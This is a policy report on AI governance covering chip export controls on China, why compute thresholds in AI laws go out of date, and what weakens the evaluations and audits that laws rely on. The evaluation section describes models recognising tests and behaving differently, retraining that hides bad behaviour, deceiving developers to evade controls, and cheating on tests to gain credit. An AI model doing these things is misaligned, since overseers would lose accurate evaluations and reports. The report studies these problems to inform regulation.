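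Nvidia then designed the H20. Its TPP of 2,368 is 32 below the lower tier's first limit, and its density of 2.9 is below the 3.2 at which a chip with that TPP would have been restricted. Nvidia used a very large die but gave buyers about 15 percent of the arithmetic it could support, which is an expensive way to make a chip. But the new limits did not cover memory or links between chips, and the H20 had more memory bandwidth than the H100 and equally fast links. It went on sale shortly before reasoning models made inference a larger part of AI computing. In February 2025 RAND urged the government to close the gap, since China could get restricted HBM by buying H20s that contained it.

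US policy changed direction several times that year. In April the government told Nvidia that it would need a licence to sell China the H20 or any chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth or link speed. In July it said it would grant the licences, and in August Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15 percent of the revenue from these sales. Chinese authorities discouraged companies from buying the H20. On 8 December, according to the law firm Pillsbury, President Trump announced that the United States would allow sales of the H200 and AMD's MI325X in return for a 25 percent fee. The H100 had needed a licence since 2022, and the H200 has the same TPP and over 40 percent more memory bandwidth.

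The final rule appeared in the Federal Register (2026) on 15 January. It covers chips with a TPP below 21,000 and total memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s. Memory bandwidth is now a criterion, but the H200's 4,800 GB/s is well within the limit. Officials now review applications for these chips case by case instead of presuming denial. An independent US laboratory must test samples from every shipment. Exporters must show that American customers will not wait longer for their orders, and must list certain foreign customers who would use the chips remotely.

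The rule also caps a chip's exports to China and Macau at half the total TPP its maker has shipped to customers in the United States. BIS wanted to keep China's computing capabilities from exceeding America's. But the cap rises with American sales and is not based on how much compute a Chinese company would need to train a particular kind of model.

Official approvals were a poor guide to how many chips arrived. BIS approved more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for China between December 2025 and May 2026, according to House records described in EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026), but the entries are labeled "Approved, not shipped". Eastland and Ford (2026), in *US approved AI chip sales for China firms, including Tencent, Alibaba*, reported that 150,000 were for Tencent, which was already on a Pentagon list of companies linked to China's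 military. In July, Li (2026) described deliveries as negligible in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*.

According to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026), by November Nvidia had reported $2.4 billion in quarterly sales of licensed chips to China, and about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong waiting for Beijing's permission to enter the mainland. Dividing the sales by the number of chips gives $4,000 a chip, far below the tens of thousands of dollars an H200 normally costs, so the two figures can't cover the same shipments. Nvidia may have booked some sales in other quarters, or the count may include chips it had not yet recorded as sold.

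On 17 November Nvidia said it had stopped shipping these chips to China but gave no reason (The Straits Times, *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*, 2026). The January rule remained in place. An analyst tracking only the rule would have expected large sales, while one tracking only deliveries might have thought Washington was still blocking them.

### What a chip metric leaves out

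TPP describes one chip, but a company can use chips it doesn't own. A Chinese developer can rent computing power remotely from a data centre in Malaysia. BIS had long advised that its rules didn't cover such rentals, because the provider ships nothing to the customer. In January 2026 the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 for the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export law to these services. BIS had supported the Act, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), but the bill had not become law by 18 November, near the end of that Congress.

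BIS issued its own rule that week, leaving open whether existing law gives it the authority. Suppliers now need a licence if they know their chips will go to a data centre that gives companies from China or other restricted countries access to more than 12 million TPP in total. That equals about 758 H100s or H200s, close to the 750 estimated in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), or about 5,070 H20s. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those online shops use. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the rule also applies when a data centre changes the use of chips it already has. According to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), it also applies when someone uses remote computing to train a model for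 a restricted company.

The rough size of the limit matters more than the exact figure. Running at full speed in 16-bit arithmetic, 758 H100s would need over four years to do the 10^26 operations at which California's law applies. A customer could still use them to adapt an open-weight model or run one for many users. The limit applies to a single data centre or a group of linked ones, so a customer might rent fewer chips from each of several unconnected operators. How useful that would be depends on how well engineers learn to train one model across distant sites.

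Chips can also reach China illegally, usually through other countries. The November rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which BIS considers more likely than most countries to be used for diversion, though it exempts many American companies operating there. Malaysia plans to make data centres disclose their AI chip imports and power use. Researchers have proposed chips that can help confirm their own location. None of these measures gives an analyst a reliable count of smuggled chips. CSIS couldn't quantify them, so it left them out of its estimate of China's computing power, which is probably too low as a result.

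Chip counts are hard to compare because chips differ in performance. CSIS projected that China would have about 4.6 million AI chips at the end of 2025 and the United States 14.3 million. The Chinese total included 1.9 million H20s and similar chips. If all of these were H20s, their combined arithmetic throughput would equal that of about 284,000 H100s. CSIS argues that national totals matter less than whether China can gather enough chips for one leading company, and that China could already match an American cluster of 100,000 chips. That second claim depends on which chips the company could assemble. Matching the arithmetic throughput of 100,000 H100s would take 100,000 H800s or about 670,000 H20s, and the H20 cluster would need many more connections between chips.

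The other chips in the Chinese total were 790,000 A800s and H800s, sold before the 2023 ban, and 1.9 million of Huawei's Ascend chips, which CSIS counted as two years of domestic production. The number of Ascends is a poor guide to their quality. In early 2025 RAND judged them uncompetitive because the Ascend 910B improved on its predecessor by only 1.2 times, while leading companies were tripling performance between generations. CSIS reported that Huawei was testing a prototype extreme ultraviolet machine and hoped to manufacture in volume by 2027. It also warned that China has good reason to hide both its strengths and its weaknesses, and that outsiders may learn of a breakthrough one or two years late.

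### Whether the controls work

Supporters of the controls expect them to constrain Chinese AI, not stop it. RAND argues that they limit how many experiments a company can run and how widely it can deploy the results. It quotes DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, who named the embargo on high-end chips as his company's main constraint. Liang had a reason to stress the controls because he would benefit if they ended, but his company was also in a good position to know.

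Critics reply that scarcity made DeepSeek more efficient. RAND answers that efficiency was improving everywhere. Over 12 years, the computing power needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months. At that rate, a company with chips 6.7 times slower would need about 22 months, or 2.7 halvings, to reach the same performance. American companies would improve at the same rate and keep their lead. So the controls might work well for staying ahead of China, but they might delay it from reaching a particular dangerous capability by only about two years. The calculation assumes that both companies have the same number of chips and that the trend continues, and neither is certain.

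CSIS expects the effect of the controls to change over time. China can assemble enough smuggled, modified and domestic chips to match today's largest training runs, but those sources would not be enough if a leading model needs millions of chips by 2030, which depends on developers continuing to scale up. DeepSeek's strong 2024 model does not show that the policy failed, because the company had bought 10,000 A100s before the controls and could still buy H800s for a year afterwards.

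One argument for selling American chips to China is that withholding them could help Chinese competitors such as Huawei. Jensen Huang, who led Nvidia until November 2026, made this argument, and Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, said that controlled sales of the H200 would strengthen the "American technology ecosystem". Nvidia has a commercial interest in the argument, but it is plausible, since developers who write software for one company's chips find it hard to switch. Beijing has weakened it, however, by restricting imports of the H200 to encourage companies to use Chinese processors. A researcher quoted in The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026) said China had largely refused deliveries even before Nvidia stopped shipping. American permission to sell cannot preserve a market that the Chinese government is closing, though the controls may have given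 Beijing a stronger reason to close it.

Better evidence could settle several of these disagreements. Engineers can measure how much training slows down on H20s or over slow links. Outsiders could in principle learn how many working chips SMIC gets from each wafer and how many chips smugglers move, though the people who know have reasons to keep quiet. Whether sales of American chips slow Huawei down is also a factual question, but it is about customers and investment, so knowledge of chip design helps little in answering it.

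Other disagreements would remain even if everyone accepted the same figures. People who agree that a control gains the United States two years can still disagree about whether that is worth tens of billions of dollars in lost sales, whether it is safer for Chinese companies to depend on American chips or to do without them, and how much retaliation to risk. China's Ministry of Commerce promised countermeasures after the November rule but didn't say what they would be.

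## Why do rules built on how AI is trained go out of date?

Nvidia redesigned its chips to get under the export limits. A model can fall below a compute threshold, the amount of training computation above which a law applies, even if its developer wasn't trying to avoid the law. The developer may have wanted to save money or found a better way to train. A threshold can therefore stop covering the models that worried its drafters even if every company obeys it.

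### Why lawmakers count operations

A law on dangerous models has to specify which models it covers before anyone knows how dangerous they are. Testing all of them would be expensive, and the results would come only after the developer had paid for the training. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, argues for counting the operations used in training instead.

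Larger training runs have generally produced more capable models. As developers increase compute, data and the number of weights together, a model's prediction errors fall along a smooth curve that researchers call a scaling law. Practical abilities improve less evenly. Early versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 could hardly do arithmetic, but scores jumped once training reached about 2 × 10^22 operations. So compute is a rough guide to what a model can do.

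Developers can also predict how many operations training will take. As a rule of thumb, a simple language model needs six operations per weight for each token of training text, two to make a prediction and about four to work out how to adjust the weight. A company that plans to train a trillion weights on 17 trillion tokens can therefore expect to use 6 × 10^12 × 1.7 × 10^13, or about 10^26 operations, before it rents any chips. Few organisations can afford that many, so a high threshold spares universities and small firms.

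The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities", and so poses systemic risk, once its training compute exceeds 10^25 operations (Article 51, ai-act-law.eu). Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate such models, restrict access to them and fine their providers up to 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). California's threshold has been 10^26 operations since January 2026. New York will adopt the same threshold on 1 January 2027 (Cooley, 2026, *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover*).

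These numbers are easier to judge as time on a cluster of chips. Suppose a company has 10,000 chips with a top speed of 10^15 FLOP/s each. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data, so training uses only a share of the top speed, called utilisation. At 35 percent utilisation:

10,000 × 10^15 × 0.35 = 3.5 × 10^18 operations per second

10^25 ÷ (3.5 × 10^18) ≈ 2.9 million seconds, or about 33 days

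The same cluster would need about 11 months to reach the American threshold, while 100,000 chips would reach it in 33 days.

A regulator could run this calculation backwards from a cloud provider's bills, which count chip-hours. If a developer's bill shows 7 million hours on these chips, the training took 8.8 × 10^24 operations at 35 percent utilisation, which is under the EU threshold, or 1.3 × 10^25 at 50 percent, which is over it. Arnold and Bernardo (2025) argue in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, their comments to the experts advising California, that developers' totals usually differ by factors of ten, so most companies will know whether a law covers them. But companies close to the threshold are the most likely to dispute the count.

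The industry also has no standard for which compute to count. Researchers' estimates usually cover only the final pre-training run. The two American laws add fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and the EU also counts the compute developers use to generate synthetic training data.

### The same ability from less training

Engineers keep finding better algorithms, cleaner data and more efficient designs, so each year a developer needs less compute to reach a given level of ability. If the requirement falls to a third of its previous level each year, an ability that first took 10^25 operations needs about 4 × 10^23 three years later. A cluster of 10,000 chips that took 33 days to do the original training would then take about 30 hours.

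The rate is uncertain. *The Role of Compute Thresholds* cites research in which better algorithms had the same effect as doubling training compute every nine months. At that rate, the compute needed for the ability falls to about 6 × 10^23 operations after three years. RAND's argument about DeepSeek cited a halving every eight months, which gives about 4 × 10^23. All of these rates put the requirement far below the EU threshold within three years. But they are averages over particular tasks, and the compute needed for a specific dangerous ability could fall much faster or more slowly.

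Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, a 2024 newsletter essay, explains why this trend will be hard to stop. US law regulates banks more strictly as they grow, but banks still want to grow. Developers, by contrast, want to use less compute even without regulation because it costs money, and a threshold gives them another reason to.

Distillation is an even cheaper method. A developer has a large "teacher" model answer many prompts, then trains a smaller "student" model to produce similar answers. Because the student learns from finished answers, the developer can skip much of the work that went into building the teacher.

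The trillion-weight model in the earlier example can serve as a teacher. Generating a trillion tokens takes two operations per weight for each token, or 2 × 10^24 operations. Training a student with 20 billion weights on that text takes 6 × 2 × 10^10 × 10^12, or about 1.2 × 10^23. Even under the EU's broad way of counting, the total is 2.1 × 10^24, about a fifth of the European threshold and a fiftieth of the American one, though training the teacher took 10^26.

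New York's AI transparency law originally covered models distilled from a frontier model if the distillation used more than $5 million of compute, according to Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026). The amended version dropped that clause, as Cooley notes, and now follows California's definition almost word for word. That definition counts later modifications to "a preceding foundation model", but a distilled model trained from scratch on another model's answers may not qualify as a modification.

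How much this matters depends on what a rule requires. Arnold and Bernardo suggest that developers could file one set of paperwork for several similar models, but that rules meant to prevent a particular use may have to cover distilled models too. A distilled model that learned to write polite emails from its teacher needs no special attention, but one that learned the teacher's hacking skills might.

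Withholding a large model only briefly delays wide access to its abilities. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* estimates that abilities first seen in the most advanced models are likely to be widely available, without restrictions, in less than a year.

### Ability added after pre-training

Until about 2024, most of a model's training compute went into pre-training. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that developers usually used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. Around September 2024, researchers found ways to use far more compute in post-training, which produced the reasoning models. Epoch AI roughly estimates that a developer using these techniques could reach the same performance with about a tenth of the pre-training, though the saving varies with the test. In its example, a developer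 who spends $20 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training with the new techniques matches an older model that cost $200 million to pre-train and $2 million to post-train.

Each GPT model before GPT-5 used more training compute than its predecessor. Epoch AI concluded that GPT-5 probably used less than GPT-4.5, though the exact figures are uncertain, and that it did better on many useful tasks such as coding. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI could improve a smaller model more quickly through post-training, and competition left it little time to experiment with a larger one. An analyst who extended the earlier trend would have greatly overestimated GPT-5's training compute. On that trend, its pre-training alone would have needed 10^27 operations, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*.

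A model that outperforms its predecessor with less compute is a problem for any rule that treats compute as a sign of ability. Epoch AI found that most of the leading models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute. Some models that used more, such as Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, didn't clearly beat their rivals.

This problem may be temporary. Post-training compute was growing so fast that Epoch AI expected it to catch up with pre-training compute within about a year. After that, developers could keep increasing it only by using more training compute in total. Epoch AI therefore predicted, almost a year before GPT-6 came out, that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5. If the prediction is right, compute and ability will rise together again, although a given ability will correspond to a different amount of compute than before.

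More post-training also makes a model's total training compute harder to predict. When post-training was 1 percent of the total, a developer could tell from its pre-training plan whether a law would apply. If reinforcement learning makes up a third of the total, a late decision to continue it can push a model over a law's compute threshold months after training began. The total also leaves out compute used for experiments. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI probably used more compute to develop GPT-5 than to develop GPT-4.5 when experiments are included.

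Extra computation at inference can improve a model's results without further training. Suppose a model solves a hard coding problem in 10 percent of its attempts, and a program can check whether each answer works. If the attempts are independent, a user who runs the model 20 times has an 88 percent chance (1 − 0.9^20) of getting at least one correct answer. The model's training compute is the same whether the user makes one attempt or 20. This method works less well when checking an answer requires laboratory work.

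*The Role of Compute Thresholds* reports that methods applied after pre-training can add as much ability as 5 to 30 times more training compute. To allow for a thirtyfold gain, a regulator could lower a threshold of 10^26 operations to about 3 × 10^24, but that would cover many more developers, most of them harmless.

Arnold and Bernardo point out that with the same amount of inference, a model with more training compute still tends to do better. Training compute is therefore still useful for ranking models of the same period. But a legal threshold has to mark the same level of ability from year to year, which is harder.

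### Governance misspecification

Lawyers have seen similar failures before. *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, another article from the Institute for Law & AI, borrows its central idea from AI research. In 2016, OpenAI researchers wanted a system to win a boat-racing game but trained it by rewarding it for scoring points. The system learned to drive in circles collecting bonuses and crashing into other boats, and it never finished the course. Points were a proxy, something easy to measure that stands in for what people want.

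The article argues that laws use proxies too. Governance misspecification occurs when a legal rule depends on a proxy that fails to serve the rule's purpose. An overinclusive rule covers things its purpose gives no reason to cover, and an underinclusive rule misses things it should cover. Some error is acceptable. A speed limit of 55 miles an hour catches some safe drivers and misses some dangerous ones, but it is much easier to enforce than an order to drive safely.

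The closest precedent for compute thresholds is the American export limit on supercomputers. In the 1990s the government wanted to keep computers that could help design nuclear weapons out of certain countries, and it defined a supercomputer by the number of operations it could perform per second. The limit was 195 million in 1991. Ordinary computers soon passed it, and officials raised it repeatedly, reaching 85 billion in 2000, more than 400 times the original. By then engineers could link many cheap, unrestricted machines into a cluster faster than most supercomputers, but the government kept the measure until 2006.

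Another law failed because it was written with one technology in mind. In 1992 Congress passed a law on home copying of digital music, expecting digital tape recorders to become common. Its definition of a music recording excluded files on computer hard drives. When the first MP3 players arrived, a court found that the law didn't cover them, because they copied music from hard drives.

*The Governance Misspecification Problem* predicts that a compute threshold will become overinclusive and underinclusive at once. As chips get cheaper, more companies will be able to afford a training run above the threshold, including companies whose models are no longer remarkable. As algorithms improve, models below it will gain the abilities the law was meant to catch. The article illustrates the speed with the cost of training a simple image classifier to 93 percent accuracy, which fell from $1,000 in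 2017 to $5 in 2021.

The article's historical cases were chosen to show how rules fail, and it doesn't compare them with rules that worked. The cases explain how a compute threshold could go wrong, but they don't show how often such rules do.

### A first filter

Some critics would drop compute thresholds altogether. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024) argues that more compute doesn't reliably make a model more capable, and that a more capable model isn't always more dangerous. Risk also depends on the training data, the safeguards and how people use the model. Cohere sells AI models to businesses and has an interest in light regulation.

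Some of the evidence for Cohere's first claim is weaker than it looks. Cohere lists models that outperform others with many times more weights, such as Meta's 8-billion-weight Llama 3, which beats the 180-billion-weight Falcon. Hyperdimensional also cites a Cohere model that outperformed the original GPT-4 with about an eighteenth of its weights. But training compute also depends on the amount of text. By the rule of thumb above, a model with a tenth of another's weights uses as much compute if it trains on ten times as much text.

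Cohere's second claim is stronger. *The Role of Compute Thresholds* reports that when researchers set MegaSyn, a small drug-discovery model, to look for toxic molecules instead, it found tens of thousands of candidates in under six hours. A general compute threshold would never cover a model that small. The revoked US executive order had a separate threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, but regulators may find it hard to verify what share of a model's data was biological.

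Hyperdimensional argues that if governments keep raising the training threshold to follow the most advanced models, they will regulate only a few big companies, while smaller ones reach the same abilities soon afterwards. If governments leave the threshold unchanged, the essay argues, it will eventually cover much of the industry. The essay favors adapting existing law and developing voluntary standards. It assumes that the biggest companies already take safety seriously, which a government may not want to rely on.

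*The Role of Compute Thresholds* argues that a compute threshold should be a filter that picks out models for closer examination, with test results then determining what happens to them. Tests address the real concern more directly than compute does, but they cost more, lack common standards and are harder for outsiders to verify.

Adding a second stage of review after a compute threshold helps more with harmless models that the threshold catches than with dangerous ones it misses. In the EU, the provider of a model above the threshold can argue that its abilities don't justify the classification, as Technology's Legal Edge explains. A model below the threshold never reaches the second stage unless someone has the power to add it, as the European Commission does. California defines a frontier model by compute alone, and the state can't add a model by decision.

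Defenders also reply that governments can update the number. The EU is the best test so far, because the AI Act lets the Commission change its threshold without a new law. In July 2025 the Commission was preparing to brief member states on an update. France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to spare their own companies, while experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio supported a revision that would let providers contest the presumption that a model above the threshold poses systemic risk (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*). By April 2026 the Commission still hadn't committed to an update, although tens of models were expected to pass the threshold within months (Bertuzzi, 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*). The amendments to the AI Act that took effect in July delayed other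 duties but not those on general-purpose models (Mondaq, *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*).

Updating a threshold is hard partly because better algorithms can justify moving it in either direction. If the aim is to catch every model with a given dangerous ability, the threshold has to fall, from 10^25 to about 4 × 10^23 after three years in the earlier example. Covering only the most advanced models requires raising it as companies train bigger ones. California's annual review is meant to keep the definition limited to frontier models, so a successful update could exempt models with the same abilities that worried the Legislature in 2025. The Legislature acknowledged in AGORA's text of SB 53 that models behind the frontier may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and need another law.

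Some researchers propose measuring "effective compute", which adjusts for better algorithms much as economists adjust prices for inflation. A law might refer to 10^25 operations at 2023 efficiency. There is no agreed way to calculate the adjustment, and its size depends on which test of ability is used.

### Writing assumptions that fail visibly

A researcher who recommends a threshold can't prevent these changes, but can make it obvious when they have happened by writing down the assumptions behind the threshold. "The law should cover models above 10^26 operations" rests on an unstated claim, such as "no general model below 10^26 operations can give expert help with a biological weapon", which someone can test. The claim also needs a date, because what was true of the models of January 2026 may be false a year later.

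Each assumption then needs an observation that would overturn it. For a threshold of 10^26, a policy paper might list these:

| Assumption | Observation that would overturn it |
|---|---|
| Models below the threshold lack the dangerous ability | A model trained with a tenth as much compute passes the test that led a developer to restrict a larger one |
| Developers know before training whether the law applies | A developer crosses the threshold during reinforcement learning without having planned to |
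| A distilled model is much weaker than its teacher | The student matches the teacher on the tasks that concern the law |
| Training determines what a model can do | A model fails a test on a small inference budget and passes on a large one |

The observations have to use information that someone can get. SB 53 requires developers to publish a new model's release date, languages and intended uses, but not its training compute. An official checking the first assumption would have to rely on outside estimates or the developer's voluntary disclosures. A researcher could propose that developers report compute to the regulator, at least to the nearest factor of ten. The tests also need updating, since models eventually reach the top score on any fixed benchmark.

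Someone must also be responsible for updating the rule. California's Department of Technology can only recommend a new definition to the Legislature. New York's new office can issue regulations, but the text published by the New York State Senate puts 10^26 in the law itself, so changing it would probably take another act. The European Commission can change its own threshold but has been slow to do so. A proposal should name the official who can act and set a date for the decision.

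Arnold and Bernardo list the usual objections to giving an agency this power: companies can't plan around a moving rule, the agency may extend it too far, or its staff may not know enough. They suggest fixed review dates, a stated purpose that limits how far an update can go, and money for expert advice. There is some evidence for fixed dates from a survey described in *The Role of Compute Thresholds*, in which US agencies were more likely to review a rule when the law set how often they should. But *The Governance Misspecification Problem* warns that agencies often treat such reviews as a formality. That would be harder if the law required the agency to state, for each assumption on the list, whether the observation that would overturn it had occurred.

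## What must someone know about evaluations before writing them into law?

A compute threshold only picks out models for closer examination. That examination is an evaluation, and several new laws depend on evaluations or on audits of them. People can draft such laws without running the tests, but they have to know what makes a model pass when it should fail, or fail when it should pass, because the wording of the law determines whether anyone looks for these errors.

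### What the laws rely on

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) adds detail to the AI Act's requirement for state-of-the-art testing of general-purpose AI (GPAI) models with systemic risk. Developers who sign the code promise "at least state-of-the-art" evaluations, such as question sets and human uplift studies, which compare how well people do a task with and without the model. They choose the tests and set measurable tiers for each risk themselves, and they may release a model only if they judge its risks acceptable. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), they must also bring in independent evaluators, unless the model is already proven comparably safe or they can't find any evaluators after reasonable efforts.

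On 6 July 2026, the governor of Illinois signed the first state law to require independent audits of large AI developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The audits start in 2028, and a company that skips one faces a penalty of up to $1 million the first time and $3 million after that.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". In financial accounting that phrase refers to a settled body of rules, but AI auditing has nothing as settled. The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the act, which mainly requires developers to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk. The developer chooses the thresholds its plan uses to identify dangerous abilities, so a company with a lenient threshold and weak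 tests could get a clean audit if it followed its plan.

California passed two laws on the subject in September 2026. Starting in 2029, under the first, reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), only registered auditors may audit the internal controls that companies need to comply with state law. Auditors must explain the basis for any claim that their methods are accurate, reliable or valid, and must list in each report what they couldn't examine. They must follow recognised industry standards "to the extent appropriate standards are available". Licensed accountants can meet many of these duties by following their own profession's rules.

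The second law, described in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), lets the state designate "independent verification organizations", which propose their own benchmarks and methods. The Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, calls the scheme voluntary, and no developer has to hire one. In all of these laws, someone other than the legislature decides what makes a good test.

### Whether a test measures the right thing

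Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the property it is meant to measure. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee, 2026) illustrates it with hiring software that predicts how long an applicant would stay in a job. The prediction may be accurate, but an employer who reads a low score as a sign of laziness is using it to measure something else. The paper's example of a sound test is software that detects a diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina. The disease has visible signs, and eye doctors can supply diagnoses to compare with the software's.

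Tests for dangerous abilities are usually closer to the hiring case. The Illinois act's definition of catastrophic risk includes "expert-level assistance" in creating a biological weapon. A multiple-choice biology exam is an easy way to test a model, but it measures only knowledge. To connect the score to the legal definition, an evaluator has to assume that the model's knowledge would help a real person in a laboratory. An uplift study checks that assumption more directly, but it is slower. The volunteers also have to practise on something harmless, so the evaluator must assume that the harmless task is about as hard as the dangerous one.

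Badly built tasks can also undermine a test. Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, cites a review of ten popular benchmarks for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks in several steps. Seven contained flawed tasks. In one set of airline bookings, an agent that did nothing passed 38 percent of the tasks. Another agent that scored 50 percent there may have completed as few as 12 of every 62 tasks that required action.

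A law can also rely on tests that don't exist. Caban cites an analysis that matched 194,955 public benchmark questions to the abilities and tendencies that concern the EU. About 62 percent of the relevant coverage dealt with a model's tendency to make things up. None dealt with evading human oversight, self-replication or developing AI without people. Evading the developer's control is one of three routes to catastrophe in the Illinois act, so a duty to run established public benchmarks would have left that route untested. The analysis did not cover private tests.

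### Whether the result would be the same next time

Reliability means that a test gives about the same result when someone repeats it. Models usually choose each word partly at random, so the same model can solve a problem on one attempt and fail it on the next. Evaluators therefore run each task several times and report the share of successes.

If a model succeeds in 3 of 10 runs, its true success rate, the share it would reach over thousands of runs, could plausibly be anywhere from about 7 to 65 percent. A model with a true rate of 7 percent would still get three or more successes in 10 runs about 3 percent of the time, and one with a true rate of 65 percent would get three or fewer about as often. Statisticians usually treat rates outside this range as implausible.

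If a model's true success rate is *p*, the chance that it fails 10 runs in a row is (1 − *p*)^10. At a true rate of 26 percent, that chance is 0.74^10, or about 5 percent, so 10 straight failures are consistent with a true rate as high as about 26 percent. Lowering that limit to 3 percent takes 100 straight failures, and about 300 to reach 1 percent. These figures assume that the runs are independent, and they apply only to the task the evaluator repeated. The model's success rate could be different on another task in the same field.

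Because of this uncertainty, a test with a cutoff can misclassify a model. Suppose a developer treats a model as dangerous if it succeeds in at least 5 of 10 runs. A model with a true success rate of 60 percent will still fall below that cutoff about 17 percent of the time. If the developer runs the whole test five times and reports only the lowest result, the chance that the model wrongly passes rises to about 60 percent. A law that requires "the results" of testing without requiring all of them could allow this.

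Graders add more variation, because a person or another AI model has to judge whether an answer would really have helped an attacker. Suppose two graders read the same 100 answers and each marks 10 as dangerous, but only five of those are the same. They agree on 90 of the 100 answers, but two graders who each marked 10 at random would agree on about 82. The usual correction for chance divides the 8 agreements above that level by the 18 that were possible, which gives 0.44. Caban proposes a minimum of 0.80, on a closely related scale, for scoring that decides whether a company may deploy a model. He found no figure of this kind in 26 of the 55 papers he surveyed, but he chose the papers partly to illustrate common faults, so the share across the whole field may be lower.

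### Elicitation, contamination and test awareness

A model's score also depends on how hard the testers try to bring out its full ability by using better prompts, tools, more computing time or further training. This work is called elicitation. A model that has learned to refuse hacking requests may score zero on a hacking test, but it could score much higher after someone trains the refusals away.

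An appendix to the EU code sets requirements for elicitation. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) summarises them: elicitation must be state of the art, minimise deception by the model, and match the abilities of the people who might misuse the model. The last condition requires a judgement about what those people could do. A limit of $50 of computing per attempt may be realistic for a lone amateur but far too low for a foreign intelligence service.

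Outside evaluators often get limited access and little time, so they tend to draw out less of a model's ability than its developer does. The code gives them access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. It also calls for developers to leave a safety margin for abilities that testing missed, but doesn't specify its size. A developer could base the margin on past increases in scores. If scores on similar tests had typically risen by 15 points in the months after a release, a developer with a danger threshold of 50 percent could act at 35 percent.

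Contamination occurs when the test questions, or their answers, were in the model's training data. The model can then score well from memory. This makes the model look more dangerous than it is if the test measures dangerous ability, and safer than it is if the test measures good behaviour, such as refusing harmful requests.

A model may also recognise that it is being tested, perhaps because the company in the scenario is fictional or the computer network contains suspiciously few files. If it behaves differently as a result, the test doesn't show how it behaves in ordinary use. Training the model to correct bad behaviour can make this problem worse. The European Commission's code describes a developer who trains a model on examples of bad behaviour and then finds new instances harder to detect. A model could therefore fail a test, be retrained, and pass because its bad behaviour had become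 less visible.

The Illinois act depends on telling tests from ordinary use. Developers must report a model that deceives them to get around their controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it. The exception is sensible because the most careful testers would otherwise file the most reports. But if a model behaves well only when it recognises a test, developers could first learn of the problem from a real incident.

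The table shows how each problem affects the two kinds of test.

| Problem | Test of a dangerous ability | Test of good behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Weak elicitation | Model looks less dangerous than it is | Testers miss behaviour that a persistent user would bring out |
| Contamination | Model looks more dangerous than it is | Model looks safer than it is |
| Test awareness | Model may hold back | Model may behave better than usual |
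| Too few runs | Error in either direction | Error in either direction |

### When the method decides the score

The nonprofit METR reports a model's "time horizon", the length of task that the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In June 2026 METR published three horizons for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol: 11.3 hours, 71 hours and more than 270 hours. They differed in how METR scored runs in which the model cheated by exploiting a flaw in the test to get credit without doing the work as intended.

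A model's measured time horizon can depend on how the evaluator scores cheating. Suppose a model makes 20 attempts at tasks of a certain length. It completes 8 honestly, cheats on 4 and fails 8. If cheating counts as failure, the success rate is 8 in 20, or 40 percent. If the evaluator discards the cheating runs, it is 8 in 16, or 50 percent. If cheating counts as success, it is 12 in 20, or 60 percent. The time horizon is the task length at which the success rate is 50 percent, so these three scoring rules put it below, at and above this length, respectively.

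METR had already cautioned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) that its tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, which two of the three figures exceed. A law covering models with horizons above 24 hours would include or exempt GPT-5.6 Sol depending on a scoring rule the drafters may never have considered. None of the scoring rules is right for every purpose. A company that wants to know how much work it can delegate should count cheating as failure, while an official worried about hacking might see cheating as a relevant skill.

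The harness, the software that connects a model to a test, can matter as much as the scoring. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of interactive puzzles, all of which people can solve. On 3 September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, published two scores for GPT-6 Astra in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The model scored 62.7 percent with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9 percent with a second harness that used features OpenAI designed to manage what the model keeps in view.

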